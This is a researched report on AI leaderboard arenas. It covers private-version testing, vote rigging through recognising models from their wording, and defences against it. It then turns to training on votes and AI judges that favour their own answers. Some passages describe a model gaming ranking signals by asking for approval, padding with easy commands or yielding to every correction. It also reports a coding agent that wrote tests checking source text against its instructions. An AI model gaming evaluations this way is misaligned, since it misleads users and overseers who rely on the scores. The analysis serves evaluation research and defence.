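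Expert requests separate the models more than requests in general do. When LMArena compared samples with equal numbers of votes, the scores of the top 30 models spanned 56 points on all requests, 66 on hard ones and 84 on expert ones. Either the models differ more on difficult work, or the people who ask expert questions judge more consistently. In both cases, the expert ranking would be more informative.

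Votes also partly match the judgments of professionals. LMArena compared its expert ranking with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, which relies on expert annotators. The five models that appear in both are in the same order, except that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are swapped. Those two were only 4 points apart on LMArena, well within the margin of error. Five models are too few to prove much, but the result is some evidence that votes on difficult requests reflect professional judgment.

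LMArena also recalculated the ranking, giving equal weight to each of the eight largest fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1450 points and Claude Opus 4.1 second with 1445, although Claude models led in software and mathematics.

Arena later compared leading models across seven categories of web app and found that their ranks could also change considerably within web development, from one category to another.

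Better information about the voters would help. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, took users' most recent job titles from their résumés, unless they declined, and grouped the titles into 12 professions. It used 108,176 requests from battles on its own platform to study how preferences differ between professions. A hospital could use data like these to see how medical staff voted, whereas Arena can only show how its voters as a whole voted on medical questions.

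Even voters with the right expertise can judge only what the platform shows them. The table lists what voters can see in each kind of comparison and how far it is safe to generalize from their choices.

| What people judge | What the user can see | What stays hidden | Safe inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions | Two short pieces of code and the file around them | Whether the code works when it runs, how long it stays in the file and which model was slower | Programmers more often accept this model's suggestion at first sight |
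| Running apps | The design and the main functions, after a few minutes of use | Security, behaviour with many users, rare errors and, unless the user reads the code, how easy it is to change | People who briefly try both apps more often prefer this model's |
| Agent runs | Two results and a recording of the steps | Work done outside the visible screen, and how the agent would handle private accounts or payments | Users more often prefer this agent's run on short tasks that need no account |
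| Work sessions | One agent's messages and files, over a whole job | What another agent would have done with the same job, and whether unchecked claims in the agent's report are true | In Arena's harness, users react better to this model's work than to the average model's |

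## How the rankings can be gamed

A high place on a popular ranking is good publicity, so developers have a reason to raise their rank without building a better system. They can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, cast false votes, or tune a model to voters' tastes. Arena also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, which gives it a reason to accommodate them. Researchers have studied these problems mainly in chat rankings and much less in code and agent rankings.

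### Publishing the best of many versions

Arena lets developers enter several unreleased versions of a model in battles under code names, and it publishes scores only for models that become publicly available. A developer can therefore test ten versions, release the one with the highest score and keep the other nine scores secret.

The highest score is likely to be partly luck. Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of the same model, and each copy takes part in 3,000 battles. Each score has a standard error of 347/√3,000, or about 6.3 points. The highest of the 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so the developer would publish a score about 13 points too high. The table shows the expected excess in points for other numbers of copies and battles.

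| Identical copies tested | 3,000 battles each | 1,000 battles each | 400 battles each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 17 | 27 |
| 27 | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| 50 | 14 | 25 | 39 |

If the versions differ in quality, testing also finds the better ones. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 battles each, the top-scoring version would on average be about 38 points better than a typical version, and luck would add another 4 points to its score. Most of the gain would then reflect a real preference among Arena's voters, but a rival that tested only one version would not have this advantage.

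*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused the platform of giving this advantage to a few large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the others work at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. They combined data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports how many private models each developer had in a sample of about 5,800 battles, collected between January and March 2025. Meta had 27, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. Including Arena's ranking for questions about images adds 16 more from Meta. The startup Reka had one private model, and academic laboratories had none.

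The researchers also tried the method themselves by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. A 17-point gap is indeed ordinary noise when each score has a margin of about 21 points, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from that noise. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is slightly more than chance would usually produce, so those versions probably did differ.

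The two sides disagree most about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, says the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. Arena's own simulation, which measured only luck, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

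Arena adds that the effect of this luck shrinks as new votes arrive. In the example with 27 copies, another 3,000 battles after release would cut the excess from 13 points to about 6. But Arena used to announce a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. The excess was largest at launch, when a score gets the most attention.

Arena also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if every developer has the same opportunity, but Singh and colleagues say only a few knew about it. Arena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere from January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI.

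Singh and colleagues count four private Cohere models on the chat ranking and say they entered these for their own experiments. Even with a public policy, large companies gain more from unlimited testing because they have more versions to test, as Arena acknowledges.

### Unequal battles, removals and data

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles. The peak was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often to improve the user experience, and that its policy disclosed this. Its current rules typically give each public model the same chance of selection.

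Extra battles make a model's score more precise but don't raise it. They also give the developer more data, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of their models' battle data.

Singh and colleagues estimated that proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google, while open-weight models received 29.7% and fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. The researchers' two open categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

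Models also disappeared from battles without notice. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, but the official list of retired models named only 47. The 205 included 89% of open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

Removing models can distort a ranking when users' requests change. Singh and colleagues simulated battles between four invented models and shifted the mix of tasks halfway through. When they removed one model at that point, the final order differed from the order with all four competing throughout, because the removed model's score reflected mostly the old tasks. If removals leave two groups of models with no battles between them, the groups can't be ranked against each other.

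To find out how much the data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, where GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
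|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena fairly objected that Arena-Hard is a static benchmark with an AI judge, so the result can't show how much a model would gain in human votes. Ordinary conversations from another source might also have helped, because the rest of the training mixture consisted of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

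The experiment suggests that training on Arena's data prepares a model for the kinds of requests Arena users make. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### What Arena changed, and the Llama 4 episode

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once (for example, three). They also asked it to remove open and proprietary models at equal rates, give more battles to models with uncertain scores, and list every removal.

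Arena promised smaller changes. It said it would state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, and mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would call the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. By 2026 Arena's changelog directed readers to a public record of retired models.

The provisional label warns readers about luck, but a developer who tests exactly ten versions avoids the label. Readers also don't learn how the unreleased versions scored. Calculating public scores only from votes cast after release would be simpler and would remove the luck from private testing.

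The dispute continued after these promises. *The Leaderboard Illusion* still says, in the abstract of its NeurIPS conference version, that undisclosed private testing benefits a handful of developers, who can withdraw scores they dislike.

Rankings can also mislead when the version on Arena differs from the one people can use. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, and users were confused because they found it worse than some models ranked below it. Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. This may explain the confusion. Voters may well have preferred that version, but readers assumed its rank applied to the model Meta had released.

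Arena responded to the criticism by saying that it had helped Meta with testing before release, as it had helped many other developers. More votes would not have solved this problem, because they would only have produced a more precise score for the wrong version. For an open-weight model such as Maverick, Arena could download the public files and run those in its battles.

### How many false votes move a rank

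A dishonest voter has to know which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google, Berkeley and three other universities, tested how easily the platform's anonymity could be broken. With suitable prompts, a simple program that compared the wording of replies could recognize a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy for most models tested. Reply length alone gave about 63% to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

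The researchers then added false votes to a copy of the ranking based on 1.7 million real votes, assuming that the program was right 95% of the time. Because Arena chooses the models at random, a dishonest voter must send many requests before the target model appears.

| Change in rank | False votes | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
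| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The number of votes is small compared with the 1.7 million used to build the ranking, but one person would struggle to send 45,000 requests by hand.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that false votes can help a model even in battles where it doesn't appear. The ranking system calculates all models' scores together, so a false defeat for a close rival can lift the model above it. With 20,000 false votes, this method raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 for votes cast only when the chosen model appeared.

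The researchers write that hundreds of votes can be enough to raise a model's rank. But their main simulation used 20,000 votes and assumed the voter knew every model's identity. In one set of tests, the chosen model also started around 92nd place, where a small gain in score is enough to pass several others. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average rise was 3 or 5 places, depending on the method.

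Their program also correctly identified the model that wrote 328 of 360 replies from the live platform, though these replies came from only three models.

Neither research team cast false votes on the real ranking, and both warned Chatbot Arena in 2024. At the time of the first study, the platform knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. This is mildly reassuring, but a successful attempt would be hard to notice.

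### Careless voters

Voters can also distort a ranking without meaning to. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones to simulate voters who click without reading. They compared the effect of these random votes with that of false votes for a chosen model.

| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% false votes for the model |
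|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Random votes favour no particular model, so the changes in the third column probably reflect chance. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the data, so each had few votes. More votes would reduce these random changes but not the effect of a constant share of false votes. The 10% figure for careless voting is an assumption, since the researchers could not estimate how many voters are careless.

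A platform can't identify careless voters by disagreement alone, because careful voters can disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. Their agreement never rose above about 0.27, and was sometimes below 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers suggest asking voters to explain their choices, or checking whether a person's votes as a whole produce a ranking similar to other people's.

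### Which defences work

Most defences make cheating more expensive but not impossible. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a campaign against an undefended platform would cost about $440, almost all of it to build the program that recognizes the model. The researchers worked with Arena's developers to test and introduce protections. In early 2025, Arena already had bot detection, limits on voting and checks for suspicious users, and was adding logins and more bot checks.

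The studies tested or analysed several defences:

- **Bot checks:** Zhao and colleagues got past them in October 2024 with 100 automated requests. They voted "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking.
- **Logins and voting limits:** A dishonest voter needs more accounts, and each account costs money or effort. Logins may also change who uses the platform and what they ask.
- **Rejecting repeated prompts:** Each new prompt would cost a dishonest voter about $2.20 to prepare. The 45,000 requests needed to move a model from second to first place would then cost about $99,000.
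- **Blocking repetitive voters:** In a simulation by Min and colleagues, suspending users who kept making the same choice removed 80% of the gain from the simplest kind of cheating.
- **Comparing users with typical voters:** This catches crude cheating. But when one method mixed in about 20% normal votes, detection fell to 20%, while the gain in rank fell by less than 15%.
- **Removing unlikely results:** Discarding votes for clear underdogs cut the gain from about 10 places to 6 with one method.

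The last defence has a serious drawback, because honest voters sometimes prefer the lower-ranked model. If a new model starts with a low score through bad luck, the filter would discard some of the votes that could correct that score.

Publishing a slightly altered ranking can expose dishonest voters who follow the public ranking to look normal. Larger alterations catch more of them but make the ranking less accurate for everyone else. The prompt rule seems more useful because it makes cheating much harder, though it would also discard requests that many honest users make.

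### Tuning a model to please voters

A developer can also gain real votes by making a model more likeable, as Meta may have done with the conversational version of Maverick. Andrej Karpathy, a former Tesla and OpenAI engineer, became "a bit suspicious" of the ranking when a Gemini model came first by a wide margin. When he used the model, it performed worse than its rank suggested. Claude 3.5, which he found to be among the best, ranked much lower. The Decoder also reports that he saw small models with little real-world knowledge near the top.

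One person's experience can't show that a ranking is wrong, because his work may differ from that of most voters. But his observation about small models fits the results of style control.

Arena's users also have particular interests, which a developer can learn from the prompts. Singh and colleagues cite a released sample of 33,000 conversations that includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about the medieval poet Chaucer. At the time of their study, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded work on long documents. A developer seeking a high rank could focus on puzzles and a lively tone and neglect abilities that voters rarely test.

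Arena maintains that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, which is true if "improvement" means that Arena's voters like the model more. A friendlier tone improves a model for people who want conversation, but it doesn't help someone who needs a correct tax calculation.

Arena now adjusts for factual accuracy, which makes a pleasant but inaccurate chatbot easier to spot, but the adjustment doesn't cover code. It would be a warning sign if a model won more votes without improving on other measures. In the training experiment, for example, the win rate doubled while the MMLU score stayed flat.

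### Customers who are also contestants

Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. LMArena (2026) said in January that its revenue comes from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other businesses, and that it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI. It launched its first commercial product in September 2025 and reached annualized revenue of more than $30 million by December. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that the company said the figure was $100 million by June 2026.

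In October 2026 Arena announced a $200 million investment led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. The round valued the company at more than its January valuation of $1.7 billion.

A company that depends on a few large customers has a reason not to upset them. Arena may also benefit when those customers test more versions. Sacra, which researches companies for investors, writes that Arena's revenue rises with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts. Arena therefore has a financial reason to oppose the strict testing limits that Singh and colleagues proposed.

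The Arena data that developers can use to improve their models can also help them tune a model to the ranking. Some investors value Arena partly because this data helps developers improve their models. When LMArena relaunched the platform in 2025, it quoted a Lightspeed partner who called the data "an indispensable ingredient to how frontier labs improve their products".

Arena also has its own product in this market, a router called Max that chooses which model should handle an agent's work. On 12 October 2026 Arena used its own ranking to advertise a new version of Max, claiming "frontier performance in Agent Arena" at 37% lower cost than the top models.

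Arena points to its published policies, open-source method and released data as safeguards. IT之家 reported that the company's October funding announcement said the world needs a neutral third party to test AI, and that Arena was taking on this role. Outsiders still can't check every vote that Arena counted or discarded.

The studies of private testing and false votes contain no evidence that a customer bought a higher score. The unequal treatment that Singh and colleagues found predates Arena's first commercial product, so it can't have been a reward for buying that product. Still, Arena would have a stronger claim to neutrality if it let an independent auditor inspect all the votes, named its customers, and published the number of private tests behind each released model.

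### What changes for code and agents

None of the experiments with false votes used web apps, agents or completions in an editor. The table separates what researchers or platforms have observed in these formats from what seems likely given the results for chat.

| Problem | Observed with code or agents | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Selective testing | Developers tested unreleased models on Copilot Arena, but the effect on scores is unknown | Luck matters more when each system has fewer battles |
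| False votes | Deleting 18 of 10,501 votes changed the leader on WebDev Arena | A small number of false votes could do the same |
| Recognizing models | Programs recognized models from chat replies to coding questions | Apps and agents may have recognizable habits too |
| Exploiting signals | Arena found that two agent signals rewarded the wrong behaviour | Developers could train models to raise their signal scores |

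Many systems in these rankings have few votes, so a small number of false votes can change their scores. Suppose a system has won half of its 2,000 battles against equal opponents. About 200 false wins would raise its score by 32 points, the gap between the top two models on Arena's web-app ranking in September 2026. The same increase would take about 2,000 false wins for a system with 20,000 battles, but only about 40 for one with 400 battles, which is roughly how many many entries on Computer Agent Arena have.

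Each false vote takes longer, however. On a platform with 12 agents, a given agent appears in one-sixth of battles, so 40 false votes would require about 240 battles. At 15 minutes each, the agents would need 60 hours to finish them. The platform would also spend about $178 on models and computers, and it might notice this expense before it detected the false votes.

A dishonest voter might recognize which model built an app by the app's colours and layout, or recognize an agent by the order in which it uses its tools. On Code Arena, voters can also read the code itself, which a program could analyse much as it would a chat reply. Shared instructions and harnesses probably make the models harder to tell apart. Researchers could test this by running a recognition program on saved apps and agent recordings.

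False approvals in Agent Mode seem harder to organize than false votes in ordinary battles. The model's name stays hidden even afterwards, so a dishonest user can't confirm which model they approved. Arena's Coding Index also averages about 15,400 sessions per model, though users press the approval button in only some of them.

Training a model to trigger the signals that raise its ranking could be more effective than casting false votes, because it would affect every session. The model could learn to ask for approval whenever the user seems pleased, run many easy commands to lower its failure rate, or give in to every correction. No published study shows that a developer has done this.

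In September and October 2026, Arena removed two of the easiest ways to game the rankings by redefining Steerability and the command-line signal. It explained both changes publicly, so outsiders can criticize the new definitions, but developers can also see what to aim for.

Arena could measure how easy its current signals are to exploit by running the same model with and without an instruction to ask for approval. If Task Completion rose while the quality of the work stayed the same, other developers could raise their scores in the same way.

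## Using the votes as training data

Training a model on arena votes makes it more likely to win future battles. It may also make the model more useful, or it may only make it better at pleasing voters. The outcome depends largely on which qualities voters favor and how the training method uses their votes.

### From one vote to a reward

For training, a developer stores each decisive vote as a request with two outputs: the one the voter chose and the one she rejected. A reward model takes a request and an output and returns one number, the reward r. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen outputs tend to get higher rewards than rejected ones. It does this by reducing a number called the loss:

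loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between the rewards into a probability, and the logarithm is the natural one.

Suppose a user prefers bill-splitting page A to page B, but the reward model initially gives A a reward of 0.4 and B a reward of 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model gives the user's choice a probability of only 31%, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises A's reward and lowers B's. Once A has 1.2 and B has 0.4, the probability is 69% and the loss is 0.37. A pair's effect on the two rewards is proportional to 1 minus the probability, so pairs that the model gets wrong change the model most. In this example, that factor falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

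This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where one unit of reward equals about 174 leaderboard points. A leaderboard gives each system one score, while a reward model scores each output, including pages nobody has voted on. To do this, it has to learn from past pairs which features people liked. If the chosen pages usually had both correct sums and large colourful buttons, the reward model may base its scores mostly on the buttons.

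Ties need separate treatment because counting a tie as half a vote for each side only pushes the two pages' rewards together. If both pages are useless, both rewards should also be low. Arena found that its reward models had to handle ties explicitly for this reason.

### From the reward to a better-liked model

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The aim is to maximize:

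average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is needed because a reward model is most reliable on outputs similar to those it was trained on. A language model that writes thousands of pages will produce some that the reward model scores too highly, and without a penalty it would soon learn to write mostly pages like those.

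Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs:

loss = −log σ(β × (change for chosen − change for rejected))

Each "change" is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is than the original to write that output. If training has made page A 7.4 times as likely and page B one-twentieth as likely, the changes are about 2 and −3. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47.

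DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, but it uses only the outputs in the dataset. Reinforcement learning can correct mistakes the current model makes, provided the reward model scores them low.

Votes can also train a program to choose between existing models. Arena said its router, Max, drew on more than 5 million votes when it opened in February 2026.

### What outsiders can train on

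BigCodeArena's 2025 paper compares the data that arena platforms had released. The sizes in the table come from Zhuo and colleagues.

| Platform | Released records | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 106,000 | Chat replies |
| Search Arena | 24,000 | Answers that draw on web searches |
| BigCodeArena | 14,000, of which 4,700 form the filtered set with votes | Programs in ten languages |
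| WebDev Arena | 10,500 | Web apps |
| Copilot Arena | 114 | Code completions |

LMArena's larger public set of about 140,000 battles, which it used to demonstrate its ranking software, also consists of chats. Copilot Arena's 114 records are about 1% of the votes in its paper. The small number is unsurprising because code in an open file is more private than most chat requests, but it leaves outsiders with almost nothing to train a completion model on.

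BigCodeArena kept unusually detailed records of users' messages, the environment each program ran in, the results of running it and what users did with it. A reward model trained on these records can therefore take into account how a program behaved as well as its code.

In April 2026 Arena also released the entire history of its leaderboards, covering hundreds of models in ten arenas. Researchers can use these scores to study progress but not to train a reward model, because the scores don't show which output won each battle.

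Arena keeps most of its votes private and trains its own reward models on millions of them. The public WebDev set is small compared with the 391,241 votes used for the live web-app ranking in June 2026. Arena and the developers it shares data with can therefore build better reward models than most university researchers can.

Platforms usually offer free access in exchange for users' data. Copilot Arena provided free models in return for usage data and votes, as Willison notes, and BigCodeArena made a similar offer. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) let users of the editing tool behind *EDIT-Bench* restrict what the researchers could collect, and a university ethics board reviewed the procedure. The people who prepared the benchmark also searched for and removed personal information. But a programmer who agrees to share a file may not own it, since an employer or colleagues may have written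 most of the code.

A platform can license users' requests with their consent, but it can't waive the conditions that developers place on their models' outputs. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of these outputs to train competing models. Seven of BigCodeArena's ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so only 3 of the 45 possible pairs have open-weight models on both sides. If all pairs were equally common, a developer avoiding proprietary outputs could keep only about 315 of the 4,731 votes. A researcher who only wants to study the votes faces fewer obstacles than a company training a commercial coding model.

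### Reusable tests made from arena data

A platform has to collect new votes for every new model, but researchers can reuse a test made from old votes. Zhuo and colleagues built two such tests. One, BigCodeReward, checks whether an AI judge shown the request and both programs from a BigCodeArena battle picks the same winner as the voter. The team found no obvious gap between proprietary and open judges, so a company with confidential code could run an open judge on its own machines, probably without losing much accuracy.

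The BigCodeArena paper's other test, AutoCodeArena, replaces the voter with an AI judge and ranks models by the judge's choices. GPT-5 came first, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tied for second. All three came out after BigCodeArena had chosen its ten models in February 2025, but AutoCodeArena could rank them without waiting for votes.

BigCodeReward scores judges by their agreement with voters, so a judge that misses the same bugs as the voters isn't penalized. An older benchmark for chat models, described by Frick, Li and colleagues in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, also tests whether judges can identify correct answers. It combines 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers. For each of these prompts, the researchers collected 32 answers and labelled them right or wrong. These labels make it easy to spot a reward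 model that predicts votes well but can't find the right answers. Doing the same with BigCodeArena's programs would require tests for them.

*EDIT-Bench* does include tests, and its construction shows how much work they take. Chi and colleagues started with 2,672 edits that 458 users had accepted in their editors. Just over 1,700 were in Python or JavaScript. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, trivial requests and matters of style, about 470 remained, and they managed to write working tests for 109. Translations of these into other languages brought the total to 540. (The paper disagrees with itself about the fifth language, which is Polish in one passage and Portuguese in another.)

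Five experienced programmers wrote the tests, and a second programmer reviewed each one. They had to infer what users meant from the code they had highlighted and from requests such as "do not use R style, use python style", then write tests that would accept any reasonable solution. The researchers had first tried using a coding agent to write the tests. It was good at installing the right packages, but it often wrote tests that checked for particular text in the source code, even though its instructions forbade this. A correct solution with different wording would fail such a test.

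Claude Sonnet 4 solved 64.8% of the problems, and none of the other 39 models in the study solved more than 60%. The scores agreed only weakly with those on Aider Polyglot, which uses programming exercises. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

The researchers turned only 4% of the accepted edits into problems with tests. They deliberately left out style, which many programmers care about and which votes can measure. Tests and votes therefore cover partly different work, and a developer who trains on tests alone would neglect the work that only votes cover.

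### Reward models that stand in for voters

Arena's AutoEval, which opened on 30 July 2026, uses reward models to score a new system before enough people have voted. According to Arena, it works in four steps:

1. Arena draws real requests and responses from live battles.
2. The new system answers the same requests.
3. The reward model scores both responses and turns the difference into a probability, such as 69% for the new system. This counts as a fractional vote.
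4. Arena combines these votes with the human votes for other models and computes a score in the usual way.

The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once people have voted.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model that came out afterwards. The rank correlation with the live scores was above 0.98. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. A 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of battles, so AutoEval can detect small differences.

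This is a strong test because the reward model was not trained on votes about the models it ranked. But predicting a ranking is easier than predicting an individual vote. If a reward model gets one vote in three wrong but its mistakes don't favour any particular model, they mostly cancel out over thousands of battles. For individual votes on text, Arena reports that its reward model is 8–10% more accurate than leading AI judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

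The high correlation also doesn't show that the rankings reward correct work. If voters prefer confident answers that contain mistakes, an accurate predictor of their votes will score those answers higher too. The result is useful to a developer who wants to know how a model will rank, but it reveals little about whether the model's code is correct.

AutoEval also covers code, but Arena gives no separate accuracy figures for it. Arena lists coding among the difficult cases because a judge has to consider correctness, technical quality, interface appearance and user experience together.

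A developer could also train a model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers had less reason to do this at the time of the test on models released after April, because AutoEval scores were not yet public. Human votes should eventually expose such a model, because people would like it less than its AutoEval score predicts. Arena could watch for this by publishing the difference between each model's AutoEval score and its score from human votes.

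### AI judges that prefer their own work

AutoEval learns from people's votes. A cheaper method is to ask an existing language model which output is better, but such a judge can favour its own output. On 30 September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose those responses.

If this is a relative increase, a model whose answers win 40% of human votes would choose its own answers 68% of the time. On Arena's scale, that would turn a 70-point deficit into a 131-point lead. Individual judges can differ widely from the average, so a developer should check how much a particular model favors its own answers before using it to grade others.

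A judge may also choose its own answer because it is the better one. Arena's comparison with human votes accounts for this only to the extent that the voters are right. *Play Favorites* (2025) used a better standard for quality: expert human annotations on more than 5,000 answers. Some of the nine AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still scored their own answers higher than the quality justified. These judges also favoured other models from the same family.

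A judge's bias matters more in training than in ranking, where it puts some systems in the wrong place. A model trained on the judge's choices learns to write more like the judge. If that model later judges another, the bias can build up from one generation to the next, without human votes to correct it.

Using a large group of judges can reduce the problem. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) combines the choices of many models and reports up to 97% correlation with human judgments in tests on 66 models. The judges' biases towards their own answers partly cancel out, but a bias that most judges share, such as one towards long answers, does not.

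### Training image models on five million votes

The clearest direct test Arena has published of training on its votes involves images, not code. On 2 October 2026, Arena described a method that uses 5 million votes on pairs of images and combines two rewards. One reflects people's preferences, and the other comes from rubrics, which are written criteria that a judge checks one at a time, such as whether the picture contains the requested number of people.

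The invented example below shows why a developer might combine the two. Both rewards run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight.

| Image | Preference reward | Rubric reward | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful, but with four people where the user asked for three | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Plainer, with three people | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Training on the preference reward alone would favour the beautiful image. The rubric penalises ignoring the request, but someone has to write good criteria and the judge can still make mistakes.

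Arena applied the method to two publicly downloadable models. FLUX.2-dev rose to second place on the live image leaderboard, and Ideogram 4 overtook every publicly listed open-source model. These results are strong evidence that training on votes can help a model win more votes, because the rankings come from live votes.

A rank doesn't show how large the improvement was. On 3 June, Arena (2026) ranked an open Ideogram model ninth with 1204 points, behind eight proprietary models, so it was already the highest-ranked open model. If that entry was Ideogram 4 before the extra training, its later lead over open models is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds, unless stronger open models had joined since. Second place for FLUX.2-dev is stronger evidence, because the second-place model in June was proprietary and had 1280 points.

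Both results come from the platform whose votes supplied the training data, so they don't show whether professional designers or people who never use Arena would also prefer the new images. An earlier experiment has the same limitation. According to LMArena, researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with nine different reward models and compared them using 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. In the training experiment from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the gain on Arena-style prompts did not carry over to a test of general knowledge.

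Arena has better outside evidence for its image reward model, which it had trained on more than 3 million pairs by July. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks, including generating images from text. Arena says that on this task its model came first among reward models that score one image at a time, more than 9 points ahead of the next. The preferences of Arena's voters therefore overlap a good deal with those of experts. Other kinds of judge were not part of that comparison and may do better.

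For code, the results are most encouraging for work that people can judge by looking, as they do with images. A reward model trained on votes could probably improve the layout of a bill-splitting page, which voters see at a glance, but it is less likely to improve how the page stores passwords. There are also fewer votes to learn from. The web-app ranking in June 2026 was based on roughly 380,000 votes, about a thirteenth of the 5 million.

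### Why agent runs are harder to learn from

A vote between two agents covers every step they took. Suppose one agent builds the page the user wanted but deletes an old file at step 7 of 20. The other takes 19 sensible steps and then picks the wrong currency. If the user votes for the first agent, the simplest training method makes all 20 of its steps more likely, including the deletion, and makes the other agent's 19 good steps less likely. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

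Arena describes a similar difficulty with long chats. A final vote may reflect an early decision, an intermediate result or how the model kept track of the conversation, and the vote doesn't show which.

With enough votes, good steps appear more often in winning runs than in losing ones, and the mistakes average out. For example, if running the tests before reporting back raised an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, a developer would need about 1,070 battles in which only one of the two agents ran the tests to distinguish this effect from luck. Developers want to learn about hundreds of habits, but Computer Agent Arena kept only 2,201 votes in total and BrowserArena kept 109.

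A more efficient experiment would save the computer's state before an important step, let the agent continue in two different ways, and compare the results. Everything before that step would be the same, so the difference would be much better evidence about the choice made there. Computer Agent Arena can already start two identical desktops. If each comparison cost $1.24, the same as one of its battles, testing 16 steps of one session would cost about $20. That is too expensive for every session but affordable for steps such as deleting files.

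Old runs also become less useful as agents improve. BigCodeArena's votes compare models that were current in February 2025, and many of the losing programs contain errors that newer models rarely make. Even a winning program may be worse than what a current model would write, so training on it with DPO could make that model's output worse. This affects a reward model less because it can score new outputs, but it still needs recent pairs to learn finer differences. Arena found that users' expectations also change, and it trains on both old and recent votes.

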